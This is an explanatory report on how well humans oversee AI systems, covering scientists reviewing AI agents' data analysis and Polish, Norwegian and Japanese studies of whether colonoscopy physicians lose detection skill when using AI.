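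In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher used a quick check based on how flies walk. The left and right front legs alternate, so on a graph of their positions, one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

That check would miss a smaller mistake. Python counts from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language common in laboratories, counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for this, every label can shift by one video frame. The code still runs without an error and the legs on the graph still alternate, so a biologist who knew only about flies would probably have accepted the graph. The researcher knew about this danger because he also understood the software.

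Of expertise, authority and time, expertise is therefore the hardest to supply here, since an overseer needs to know both the subject and how code goes wrong. The scientists had full authority to reject the work and run it again. They also had time, because testing the agents was their job, but other users may not. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a team of five AI agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Checking the one-line answer meant reading a 7,230-word record, which takes about half an hour.

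A scientist can avoid some of this work by specifying the method before the agent starts. The laboratory found this awkward when testing agents, because very detailed instructions could give away the solution. That would not matter in everyday use, but someone who has to spell out every step may save little time by delegating. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations make review an official part of people's jobs and decide in advance who can stop an agent, revoke its access or require it to redo the work.

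Their account describes a few errors in detail but does not count how many errors the scientists caught or missed, so it cannot show how well domain experts oversee agents in general.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

All of these arrangements assume that overseers keep the skills they started with, but people may lose those skills if AI does the work that used to give them practice. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually gets worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The idea is plausible, but the article offers no direct evidence for it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the bowel with a camera.

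During a colonoscopy, physicians look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A physician's detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, and patients whose physicians have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can help by drawing a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth.

In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers started using such a system. The 19 physicians, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

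The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study was not randomized. The patients may have changed with the season, or physicians may have begun to use AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer adenomas to find in the other patients. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and still found lower odds of detection after AI arrived (odds ratio 0.69), but they could not adjust for everything that influenced which patients were examined with AI.

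A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each physician worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which physicians found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. This measure is easier to record than adenoma detection because it does not require a laboratory.

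| Physicians | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. For the experienced physicians, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is unlikely for them, though a smaller one is possible.

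The two studies may not conflict. The Polish physicians were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured how they did without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once physicians stop using AI. If so, physicians keep their underlying skill, but their habit of searching carefully weakens as long as they keep using AI. That would still be a problem for oversight, because overseers work alongside the AI every day and have to notice what it misses.

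The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid little attention to it, and people who do not rely on a system have less reason to lose skill when they use it. The main difficulty with the inexperienced group is that about 17 months passed, on average, between their first and last phases, and the practice they gained could have hidden some loss of skill. Some of them also did very few procedures in the last phase.

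Pedersen and colleagues also cite a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which followed physicians for three years after AI arrived. Detection without AI did not decline. Physicians who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while the weaker ones did not change. These results are also hard to interpret, since physicians may improve over three years for other reasons.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak, but the Polish result is worrying enough to test further. In colonoscopy, one physician watches one AI system and can ignore it at any time, so of the three elements, only expertise is in doubt. The studies measured growths found, not cancers or deaths. They may also underestimate the loss of skill among other overseers, because these physicians still handled the camera and searched the bowel themselves. Someone who only approves an AI system's reports gets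 much less practice.

Even a modest drop in detection could matter. The overseer in the break-even formula catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of good outputs, so oversight reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than 3.2% of the time. If the share of errors caught fell by a fifth, as detection did in Poland, that threshold would rise to 4.0%. The AI would probably be improving over the same period, so its error rate could fall below the threshold, and the overseer would then add more errors than they removed.

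The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practice flying without the autopilot. In colonoscopy, this could mean that physicians miss more polyps, because the inexperienced Norwegian physicians found polyps in about 8 more of every 100 patients when the AI was on. Clinics could avoid this risk by having physicians search recorded colonoscopies with the AI switched off. If the recordings included growths that the AI is known to have missed, clinics could also check whether each physician can still find them.
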